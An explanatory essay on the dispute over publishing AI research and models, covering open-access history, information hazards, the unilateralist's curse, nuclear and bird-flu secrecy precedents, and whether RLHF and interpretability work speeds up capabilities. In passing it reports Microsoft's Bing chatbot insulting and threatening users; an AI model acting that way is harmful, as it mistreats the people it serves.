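# Open science and secrecy in AI safety: the dispute over publishing research and models

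## How machine learning research became open, and why some safety researchers object

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most academic researchers in the field present their papers at large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, and they expect one another to work in the open. Anyone can read the papers for free, and many authors put their code, data and trained models online. The AI safety community, a smaller set of researchers, organisations and funders, is concerned above all with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of its members think researchers should delay, restrict or keep secret some of the work they would customarily publish. The disagreement became widely visible in 2019, when the company OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2,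 and has since spread to peer review, research collaborations and legislation.

Views differ within each camp. Some prominent academics want restrictions, and some safety researchers want more openness than companies allow. What someone proposes to withhold also matters a great deal, because "publishing" covers several separate acts.

### What there is to share

A machine learning project produces a paper describing its method and results, and usually also code, training data and a trained model.

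A paper lets readers check the reasoning, compare the results with those of rival methods and, with patience, rebuild the method. The computer scientist Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers, writing his own code without looking at the authors', and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), an analysis of how far outsiders can verify published experiments, recounts his results. They suggest that a description is often enough to rebuild a method, so releasing a paper without its code may not contain the method.

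Code lets other researchers repeat an experiment without having to reconstruct it, and shows them what the paper leaves out. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe code that does something different from what its paper claims, and score-raising tricks that authors barely mention. Training data, the examples from which the model learned, lets others retrain the model and look for faults in the examples. How much it helps to have both code and data is uncertain, because few people have tested it. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, rely on a replication study that reproduced six of seven papers with both code and data available, but only five of fifteen with data alone. These samples are tiny, but they were the best evidence Coakley and colleagues could find.

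A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter its behaviour by training it further. Researchers call a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them and outsiders can at most use the model through the developer's service. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Open weights let poorer groups study and adapt models that they could never have trained. But the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), points out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the copies or make sure that each one receives a safety update.

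Weights alone let others alter a model and build on it, but are hardly enough to repeat the work, since they do not show which data and training procedure produced them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) therefore reserves "open source" for a release of the whole production process, including data and code. Developers have used the term more loosely, and *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) objects to promoting open-weight models as "open source". Its standard for a complete release includes the training and test datasets and detailed documentation. Few models come close to that standard. One example in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) is Boltz-1, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that predicts the structure of biological molecules, whose makers also released the training data. Researchers can also publish a free paper with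 all their data and code but base the whole analysis on a model that nobody else can download or rerun. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) uses this case to show how little existing openness rules require.

### Free papers first, shared code later

Scientists had reasons for openness long before they had code to share. In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science: findings belong to the community, not the discoverer (communism); a claim stands or falls regardless of who makes it (universalism); scientists do not bend their results to private interest (disinterestedness); and they test every claim before they accept it (organised scepticism). Secrecy breaks the first norm and makes the last hard to follow, because other scientists cannot test a claim without seeing the work behind it.

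The norm took hold in machine learning through a dispute over subscription fees. The field's leading journal around 2000 was *Machine Learning*, which the publisher Kluwer sold to institutions for $1,050 a year and to individuals for $120. Kluwer also kept the copyright and at first forbade authors to post their articles on their own web pages. In 2000, MIT professor Leslie Kaelbling set up a free online competitor run by volunteers, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The following year, forty members of the older journal's editorial board, about two thirds of it, resigned and backed JMLR. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) made public in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they argued that authors received none of the revenue and so deserved the widest possible distribution. They wrote that a journal should provide access "at a cost that excludes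 no one".

Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, objected that the new journal, JMLR, had no track record, and Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, feared that a journal without page limits would be tempted to accept too much. But JMLR already came first among 74 AI journals in a citation ranking for 2002, according to its own history. Meanwhile arXiv, a server where researchers post papers free of charge before peer review, had been running since 1991, at first for physicists. Machine learning researchers adopted it so widely that many of their papers now circulate there well before they are presented at a conference.

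By 2018 open publishing was so established in machine learning that researchers boycotted a new subscription journal. Springer Nature had announced that *Nature Machine Intelligence* would start in January 2019, and researchers signed a petition promising not to write, review or edit for it. They objected to author fees as well as subscriptions. The petition had 2,160 signatures within three days, and *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) relayed a count of about 3,000 by mid-May. The petition's coordinator, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, argued in Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) that many universities can afford neither kind of fee, and that progress is faster when anyone can read the latest work and add to it. Springer Nature, which went on to launch the journal, answered that a selective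 journal costs money and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging it to a few authors.

Both campaigns concerned the price of reading a paper. Neither required researchers to release code or models, and later pressure to do so was milder. JMLR opened a section for open-source software in 2007. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS started in 2019. It combined a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors to complete when they submit. AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, adopted checklists in 2021, and ICML followed in 2023.

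The checklists probably did little to increase openness. Researchers seem to have shared code because their colleagues did. Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that pointed to public code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. But most of the improvement was under way before any conference asked for it. The researchers compared rates of improvement before and after the checklists for 35 combinations of a conference and a documentation item. Only 15 improved faster afterward, which is no better than chance.

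The norm of sharing code rests on habit and can weaken. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined accepted papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences and found that code sharing fell at all five in 2025, and had been falling at two of them since 2023. They put the current level at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference. That figure is not directly comparable with the 69% from Coakley and colleagues, who left out theoretical papers and counted any mention of a link to code. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted all accepted papers and ran an automated check on the repositories, some of which have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more. Several of these conferences still only encourage authors to submit code, and tell reviewers that they need not read it.

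### What companies held back

Company laboratories adopted these open practices only in part. Two earlier studies, with data up to 2016, found that papers with industry authors shared code less often than academic papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues list the usual reasons as legal constraints, security and the wish to slow competitors down, but find them unconvincing. They argue that withholding code gains a company only a little time if the paper gives enough detail to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. Companies usually compromise by releasing the weights and the code to run the model, sometimes under a restrictive licence, while keeping the training code private.

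Coakley and colleagues found that, from 2018 onwards, papers with a company author documented their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic papers did. Over the same period, however, the share of papers with a company author fell from its peak. Selection is the likely explanation, since the work companies still send to conferences may be close to academic research or may no longer give them an edge. Good documentation in published papers is therefore poor evidence about the work companies don't publish.

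Individual companies also set their own terms. At its founding in 2015, OpenAI promised to share its patents and encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Google said in 2019 that it generally shared research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. In 2023 Meta published the code and training details of its Llama model but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved.

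### The safety community's two worries

The safety community has members in universities, nonprofit institutes and AI companies. It overlaps with academic machine learning. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all signed the 2001 letter calling for free access to papers, and later became some of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. The community's case for holding work back rests on two worries.

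One reason some safety researchers object to openness is the risk of misuse. A criminal or a hostile government could use a published method or model to spread disinformation, break into computer systems or help build a weapon, and the researchers who published it would have no control over that use.

The other objection is that published advances help every laboratory, including careless ones, build more powerful systems sooner. If such systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, they could pursue aims their makers never intended and be impossible to stop.

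The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research to remain open to all, but also for limits on access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, start from this conflict and suggest that people who disagree about it mostly hold different beliefs about facts. One question is how bad misuse would be compared with the dangers of secrecy, such as a few rich laboratories and countries gaining control of the technology. Another is whether withholding something helps at all if another group will soon build and release it, although a delay may still give people time to prepare defences. A third is how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which affects whether it is worth building the habit of caution now. Some people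 value openness for its own sake, and evidence on these questions would not change their minds.

### What researchers thought in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, out of a list of seven. A rating of 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share the part, 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share it every time.

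| Part of the research | Mean score (0–5) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

Responses differed more at the top of the scale than the averages suggest. While 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry, but the samples may have been too small to reveal one. On the trained model, academics averaged 3.54 and industry researchers 3.05, with only 42 answers from industry.

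The survey also asked about pre-publication review, which it defined as the senior authors spending at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing any work with some chance of harmful effects, with the option of leaving parts out. Of those who answered, 59% said institutions should practise this and 33% disagreed. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to favour review. Yet in 2019 they were no less supportive of sharing than their colleagues.

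These opinions come from a self-selected sample surveyed before ChatGPT, so they are historical evidence. They do show that, from early on, the norm of sharing was close to absolute for ideas and results but much weaker for the model itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya noticed the same pattern in practice that year, when few laboratories always published systems that others could simply run. The worry about misuse therefore meets less resistance than the worry about speed. Misuse is largely a reason to withhold weights, which most respondents did not think researchers had to share every time, whereas the worry about speed is a reason to withhold methods, which almost everyone thought researchers should share.

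## What an information hazard is

Safety researchers who want to withhold work, whether they fear misuse or faster progress, often call it an information hazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An unpublished finding can therefore already be a hazard, because somebody may leak it.

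### How true information can do harm

Bostrom first sorted information hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, which nobody could guess from a description of the model.

An idea hazard is an idea that can be dangerous even without details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission might be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and once one country has exploded such a bomb, every other government knows that it can be done. Many machine learning methods probably spread this way, since Edward Raff was often able to rebuild them from their published descriptions alone. A company that announces a new AI capability but keeps the method secret still shows its rivals that the capability is possible.

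Information that is already public can become more dangerous when someone points to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are many ways to do harm, and drawing attention to an effective one saves an attacker from having to find it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that American officials' worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Clumsy censorship can have the same effect, since people infer that a secret must be worth having.

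Two other kinds are less obvious. In a template hazard, people copy a whole pattern of behaviour or organisation that nobody has written down, as when a firm imitates how a successful competitor runs its business. In a signalling hazard, a message is dangerous because of what it reveals about its sender. Bostrom gives the example of a subject that attracts cranks. Serious academics avoid it because they fear being taken for cranks, and an important question goes unstudied.

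He also sorted hazards by their effects, and this second list is closer to the safety community's two worries. He calls a published result an enemy hazard if it strengthens a particular enemy. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people abilities that turn out to be harmful, even if there is no enemy. Basic research in physics, for instance, helped make nuclear weapons possible. One of his examples is AI that surpasses human intelligence.

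### What the term covers and what it leaves out

Bostrom excluded false information, even though it can do harm. A fake news story written by a language model is not an information hazard, then, but accurate instructions for building the model might be. Offensive content is mostly a separate problem, because an insult can hurt people without telling them anything true. The boundary is slightly less clear when a vivid account of real events disturbs readers more than a dry one would, which Bostrom did count as an information hazard.

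Dual-use research is work that can serve both good and harmful ends. The term covers the research itself and any materials it produces, while an information hazard is a risk from spreading knowledge. A stolen vial of virus, for example, is dangerous even if the thief learns nothing. Officials also use the term more narrowly. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, US government policy on dual-use research covered seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and they pointed out that work outside those limits could also produce dangerous information.

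Trade secrets are hard to separate from information hazards because Bostrom's definition does not specify who has to suffer the harm. He counted the risk that a rival obtains a company's intellectual property as an information hazard to the company, and even the risk that the police learn where a criminal is as an information hazard to the criminal. By that standard, a company is managing an information hazard whether it hides a training method to protect its profits or to prevent a catastrophe. An outsider cannot tell which motive the company has from the word "hazardous" alone.

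Some writers on AI risk want a different word for information that endangers society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about advanced AI, complained that "infohazard" had acquired mystical overtones because people used it for knowledge that harms whoever learns it. In *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky (2022) proposed keeping the word for that unusual case, such as a spoiler for a novel you are halfway through. His contrasting example was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not hurt you, and you might even profit from it, but society would much rather that nobody knew. He settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information.

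Nearly all the AI research in dispute would be exfohazardous, since a training method does not harm its reader. But "exfohazard" has not replaced "information hazard". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that people in biodefence already used the older term in Bostrom's broader sense, and they still do. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024), for example, uses "information hazards" for knowledge that changes a threat by spreading.

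### The unilateralist's curse

If several researchers independently find the same dangerous result and one of them publishes it, the others' restraint achieves nothing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked out how often to expect this even if everyone means well.

In their model, each person wants to do what is best for everyone but cannot tell exactly what publication would do. Each makes an estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Say that publication would in fact be harmful, and let p be the chance that any one person mistakes it for beneficial. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p. All n of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody publishes is:

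1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose ten people independently decide whether to release a harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the result gets out about 65% of the time even though nobody in the group is reckless. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each person's chance of error would have to fall to about 1%.

The 65% figure depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always reached the same verdict, the risk would stay at 10%. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to err and that a single release does all the damage. In one respect it understates the risk for AI, because the people in the model gain nothing by publishing. Real researchers earn reputations from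 it and companies may earn money, so they are likely to publish more often than they would through honest error alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. One method is to imagine being the only person in the group who thinks publication is safe, and ask what that implies about one's own judgement. For one version of the model, in which typical errors have a size of 1, they calculated that a sole possible publisher should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two possible publishers and to 1 with four. Other methods are to hold a vote or defer to an existing institution, such as a journal that screens papers for dangerous content. The group could also discuss the result first, but if it is dangerous, the discussion may itself spread the information.

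The same arithmetic applies when any one person can stop a release, a case Bostrom and colleagues call "formally equivalent". If a useful paper needs the consent of ten reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, at least one of them will block it 65% of the time. The curse is therefore an argument for caution only where any one person can publish, and it becomes an argument for overruling a lone objector where any one person can veto. A laboratory with several layers of internal approval could easily be subject to single vetoes even while anyone in the wider field can publish alone.

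Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which a few scientists had something close to a veto. In 2013, researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. With their journal's permission, they withheld its genetic sequence, which sharply limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked, a discovery the secrecy had delayed.

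Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history gives their principle no clear support. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, he would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Either explanation could be true, but they offer no data for it. Their model shows which way a group will tend to err, but not whether scientists today publish too much.

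### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried for years about a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used private papers and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's attempt to arrange this.

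Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction improbable and believed that publication was basic to scientific morality. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop. After weeks without a cable, the Paris team assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

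Szilard and Fermi had by then found the same thing. After a long argument with Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, Fermi accepted that he was in the minority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. His friends cabled Paris to ask the French to join a secrecy pact. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it could work.

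The French refused. Joliot-Curie had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, and his team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others broke it, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of German hands. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, gives a simpler explanation, that an American letter on the subject had already appeared in *Physical Review*. The letter had been sent in before all the Americans joined the pact. Weart's version draws on the French team's memories and is probably fuller. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year.

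Censorship finally took hold in the spring of 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to which the editors of American journals would send doubtful papers, and the National Research Council set one up. It had no legal force, but the Smyth Report describes it as very successful. By then, published work had already shown that fission releases two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that matters. But American and British physicists withheld several later findings: that carbon would work in a reactor, that a reactor could produce plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 could be separated to make a bomb. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium sent their results to *Physical Review* but kept the details out of print until after the war.

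Szilard was right that secrecy could still be worthwhile after the first results were out. His pact failed because it needed everyone's agreement and one capable team did not trust the others to keep their word. The later censorship involved fewer countries and had a war to justify it. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through a single editor's office, which served as a convenient checkpoint. Machine learning has no such checkpoint because papers circulate before peer review.

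The secrecy of 1940 also aimed only to keep findings from an enemy, and the people who held them went on to build the bomb. People who mainly fear misuse by a hostile government may consider that a success, but it offers little reassurance to those who would prefer that the technology not exist yet, as many who worry about advanced AI would.

A government that knew how to make a bomb still needed uranium and enormous factories. The cost of training a leading AI model is a similar barrier, so publishing a training method does not put such a model within everyone's reach. Publishing the weights does, or nearly does, because copying a file costs almost nothing and running a model costs far less than training it. The fission case is therefore a better guide to withholding methods than to withholding models.

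### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Lewis and colleagues, citing the World Health Organization, count 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases from 2003 onwards. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered the virus so that it spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. Both had submitted papers to journals when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, began considering the matter.

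The board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists doing this kind of research declared a moratorium, and governments and the World Health Organization held meetings. In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full later that year. The moratorium mostly ended, and funders began vetting proposals for such experiments.

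Opponents of publication feared that the list of mutations would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that laboratories monitoring wild birds needed the list to recognise a natural strain that was becoming contagious. All the mutations already existed in nature, though not together in one virus. Lewis and colleagues consider the dispute largely unresolved and describe it as a choice between two adversaries, because publishing helps a deliberate attacker while withholding leaves people less prepared for a dangerous strain that evolves naturally.

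The dispute was badly timed, whichever side was right. Fouchier had already told an audience that the experiment could be done, so only the data could still be protected. The public dispute then revealed which experiment most alarmed the experts. Lewis and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider the hazards before they do the work, when they can still change the experiment or decide not to start.

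It is hard to know how often late attempts at secrecy backfire like this. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts charitable projects, noted in a review of writing on the subject that people don't hear about suppression that succeeds. The known cases are therefore a biased sample and probably make secrecy look worse than it is.

The comparison with AI holds best for timing. A laboratory that first considers the dangers after a model is finished and its researchers have talked about it is in much the same position as Fouchier's reviewers. But an editor could remove the short list of mutations from the flu papers without changing their conclusion, and a model's weights contain no comparable passage to cut. The virologists also depended on public grants, which gave governments influence over their next experiments, while an AI company that pays for its own research has no such funder to satisfy.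 And making a virus from published instructions takes laboratory skills that papers rarely convey, while someone who downloads a working model faces no real equivalent of that barrier.

### A definition that covers almost everything

Bostrom's definition requires only that true information may cause harm, and almost any useful knowledge meets that test. He concludes that information hazards are "ubiquitous", noting that even medical advances that save infants' lives can be hazardous if they lead to overpopulation. Some people in AI safety have applied the later term "exfohazard" just as widely. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, wrote that "basically all ideas/insights/research about AI is potentially exfohazardous". The reasoning is that nobody can easily tell which ideas will make AI safer, and that far more people are trying to build powerful systems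 than safe ones. If that is right, it is a reason to publish nothing, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two papers to hold back.

Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. He did not offer his typology as a rule for deciding what to restrict, and he warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. In his view, even the case for absolute openness can be framed as an information hazard, because people who see convenient exceptions to truthful reporting may stop respecting the norm.

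Lewis and colleagues consider more of what a decision to publish depends on, including how much a result adds to what is already widely available, and whether it is the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project or one of many that remain unknown. They also consider who might misuse it, because a rogue state may be able to act on something that would be useless to a lone terrorist. The answers can change as techniques become cheaper. Where they are unclear, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, arguing that underestimating a grave danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. But the scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence out of caution slowed the research that could have settled how dangerous the toxin was. Whoever decides whether to publish an information hazard must still weigh the danger of publishing it against the harm of keeping it secret.

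## The argument that safety research can speed up dangerous AI

Safety research protects people only if developers use it, which is a reason to publish it, but publishing it can also help them build more powerful AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a discovery about how a model works may show someone how to build a more powerful one. Safety researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality, meaning an unintended gain in what AI systems can do. Some of them choose not to publish work that could make AI more powerful sooner, a policy known as capabilities caution.

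The policy draws on differential technological development, an idea Bostrom put forward in 2002. He thought that nobody could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. By this standard, a paper's benefit to safety has to outweigh whatever help it gives to people building more powerful systems.

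### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for withholding some safety research goes like this:

1. Researchers need time to learn how to control powerful AI before anyone builds it.
2. Some of their results also make AI systems more capable.
3. Publishing those results brings more capable systems forward.
4. The time lost does more harm than the published results do good.

Much safety research consists of testing existing models or using them as assistants, so it matters how long researchers have with each model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that a country should rush to build human-level AI first, points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Competition also draws people away from safety work.

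Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, expects most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real failures. He also worries about an "overhang", in which people neglect an easy way to improve AI and progress is more abrupt when somebody finally uses it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), he estimated these effects for agents, programs that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and that a later day was worth about twice as much as a day now, so the gain would offset the loss.

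The result depends heavily on the guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days in place of the half day, a range that runs from a pure loss to a clear gain. He also noted that the average over all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. The overhang argument therefore justifies, at most, progress in neglected areas.

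Hardly anyone denies that some safety results raise capabilities. But Christiano expects the safety field's accidental contribution to be a small part of the total, because the field is small beside the industry and its members aren't trying to speed things up. This is a good reason not to worry about a typical paper, but it applies less to an exceptional one. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) points out that a few findings account for most of the effect, so somebody who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

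If another group would have found the same result a month later, publishing it brings AI forward by a month at most. Such rediscoveries are common. Christiano recalls that after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people discovered several times within two months that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning first. But the same reasoning shrinks the benefits of publishing. If someone else would have found a safety method a month later, publishing it only gives the world that method a month sooner. Christiano accepts this, and says that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering. Both sides are therefore weighing one small shift in timing against another.

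The benefits of publishing a safety method may outweigh the harm. If a group keeps the method secret, other developers can't use it and other researchers can't find its faults. Advocates of caution answer that the group can keep some of the benefits by sharing the method with people it trusts.

Weighing the two also requires predicting what others will do with the result, which nobody can do reliably. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought the field would often learn which use had prevailed only years after publication. Cautious researchers take this uncertainty as a reason to wait, since they can't withdraw a paper once it is published. Others see no point in guiding their work by effects they can't predict. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either conclusion. Researchers also have to judge which mistake would be worse, and that depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.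 *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical papers on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) include a short assessment of whether the method could help malicious users. This would at least make researchers consider how others might use their work, though the assessment would cover only misuse and not whether the work speeds up AI development.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

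The longest-running dispute over whether safety research has sped up AI capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI from 2017 as a step towards controlling more advanced systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 started a commercial rush.

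*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano argued that researchers could not study how training on human judgement fails until somebody had made it work. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He denied that RLHF had sped up AI much. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more valuable.

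Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, was unconvinced by the post. He commented that training on human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to a free, convenient chat window that let the public see progress they had missed.

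Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated that it would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment and so count for three to five times as much, which would turn one or two weeks into roughly three to ten. Christiano estimated his own contribution from 2017 to 2020 at a few days.

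All of these figures are guesses. One piece of evidence emerged soon afterward, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. A commenter took this to show that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was also an outsider's guess.

Even if Habryka was right about the size of the effect, we can't infer much about publishing from it. OpenAI built ChatGPT itself, and could have done so without ever publishing a paper on human feedback. The weeks in dispute result mostly from doing the research and selling the product. Publication helped other developers copy the method, which spread its commercial value and whatever safety it provides.

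### Whether to publish interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the individual parts of a trained model compute. If it succeeded, people might be able to check whether a model was deceiving them. Hobbhahn and Chan saw three ways it could also raise capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly, inspire somebody else's improvement, or give developers a tool that speeds up their experiments. They knew of no finding that had directly improved a model, but two papers on more capable models had cited an Anthropic interpretability paper as a main inspiration.

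One of the two described H3, a design for language models published in December 2022. *Interpretability externalities case study* describes how the H3 researchers drew on Anthropic's identification of "induction heads", parts of a model that detect when a sequence is repeating itself and predict that it will continue. The researchers used this work to design an alternative to attention, the mechanism by which standard models relate each word to the others, that needs less computation. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, n², while H3's grows with n log n. When a text is 10,000 words long instead of 1,000, attention needs a hundred times as much computation and H3 about thirteen times as much.

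Chan thought that H3 should change few minds, because he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted once developers built larger models. Later work counts against that judgement. Mamba, a design published in December 2023, reused part of H3, and IBM has since combined Mamba with attention in commercial models. Still, induction heads were only one of many influences on this work, which might well have happened without them.

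The harder problem is that interpretability research may be safe to publish only while it is of little use. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that its value for safety and for capabilities rise together, since both come from understanding the model. One commenter wrote that "it's all one tech tree", and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. He wanted to understand networks well enough to write out their algorithms by hand, and expected that this would make AI much more capable. If he is right, a record of harmless publications mainly shows that the field has not yet reached that level of understanding.

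The people who replied disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Several wanted to publish nearly everything, because so few people work on interpretability that each additional researcher matters more there than in the rest of AI. One commenter quoted an argument that interpretability will improve as ordinary software does, through thousands of users who complain and make small fixes. Its writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models. Secrecy would do much less harm if the problem could be solved by one brilliant insight, which a small group could have in private.

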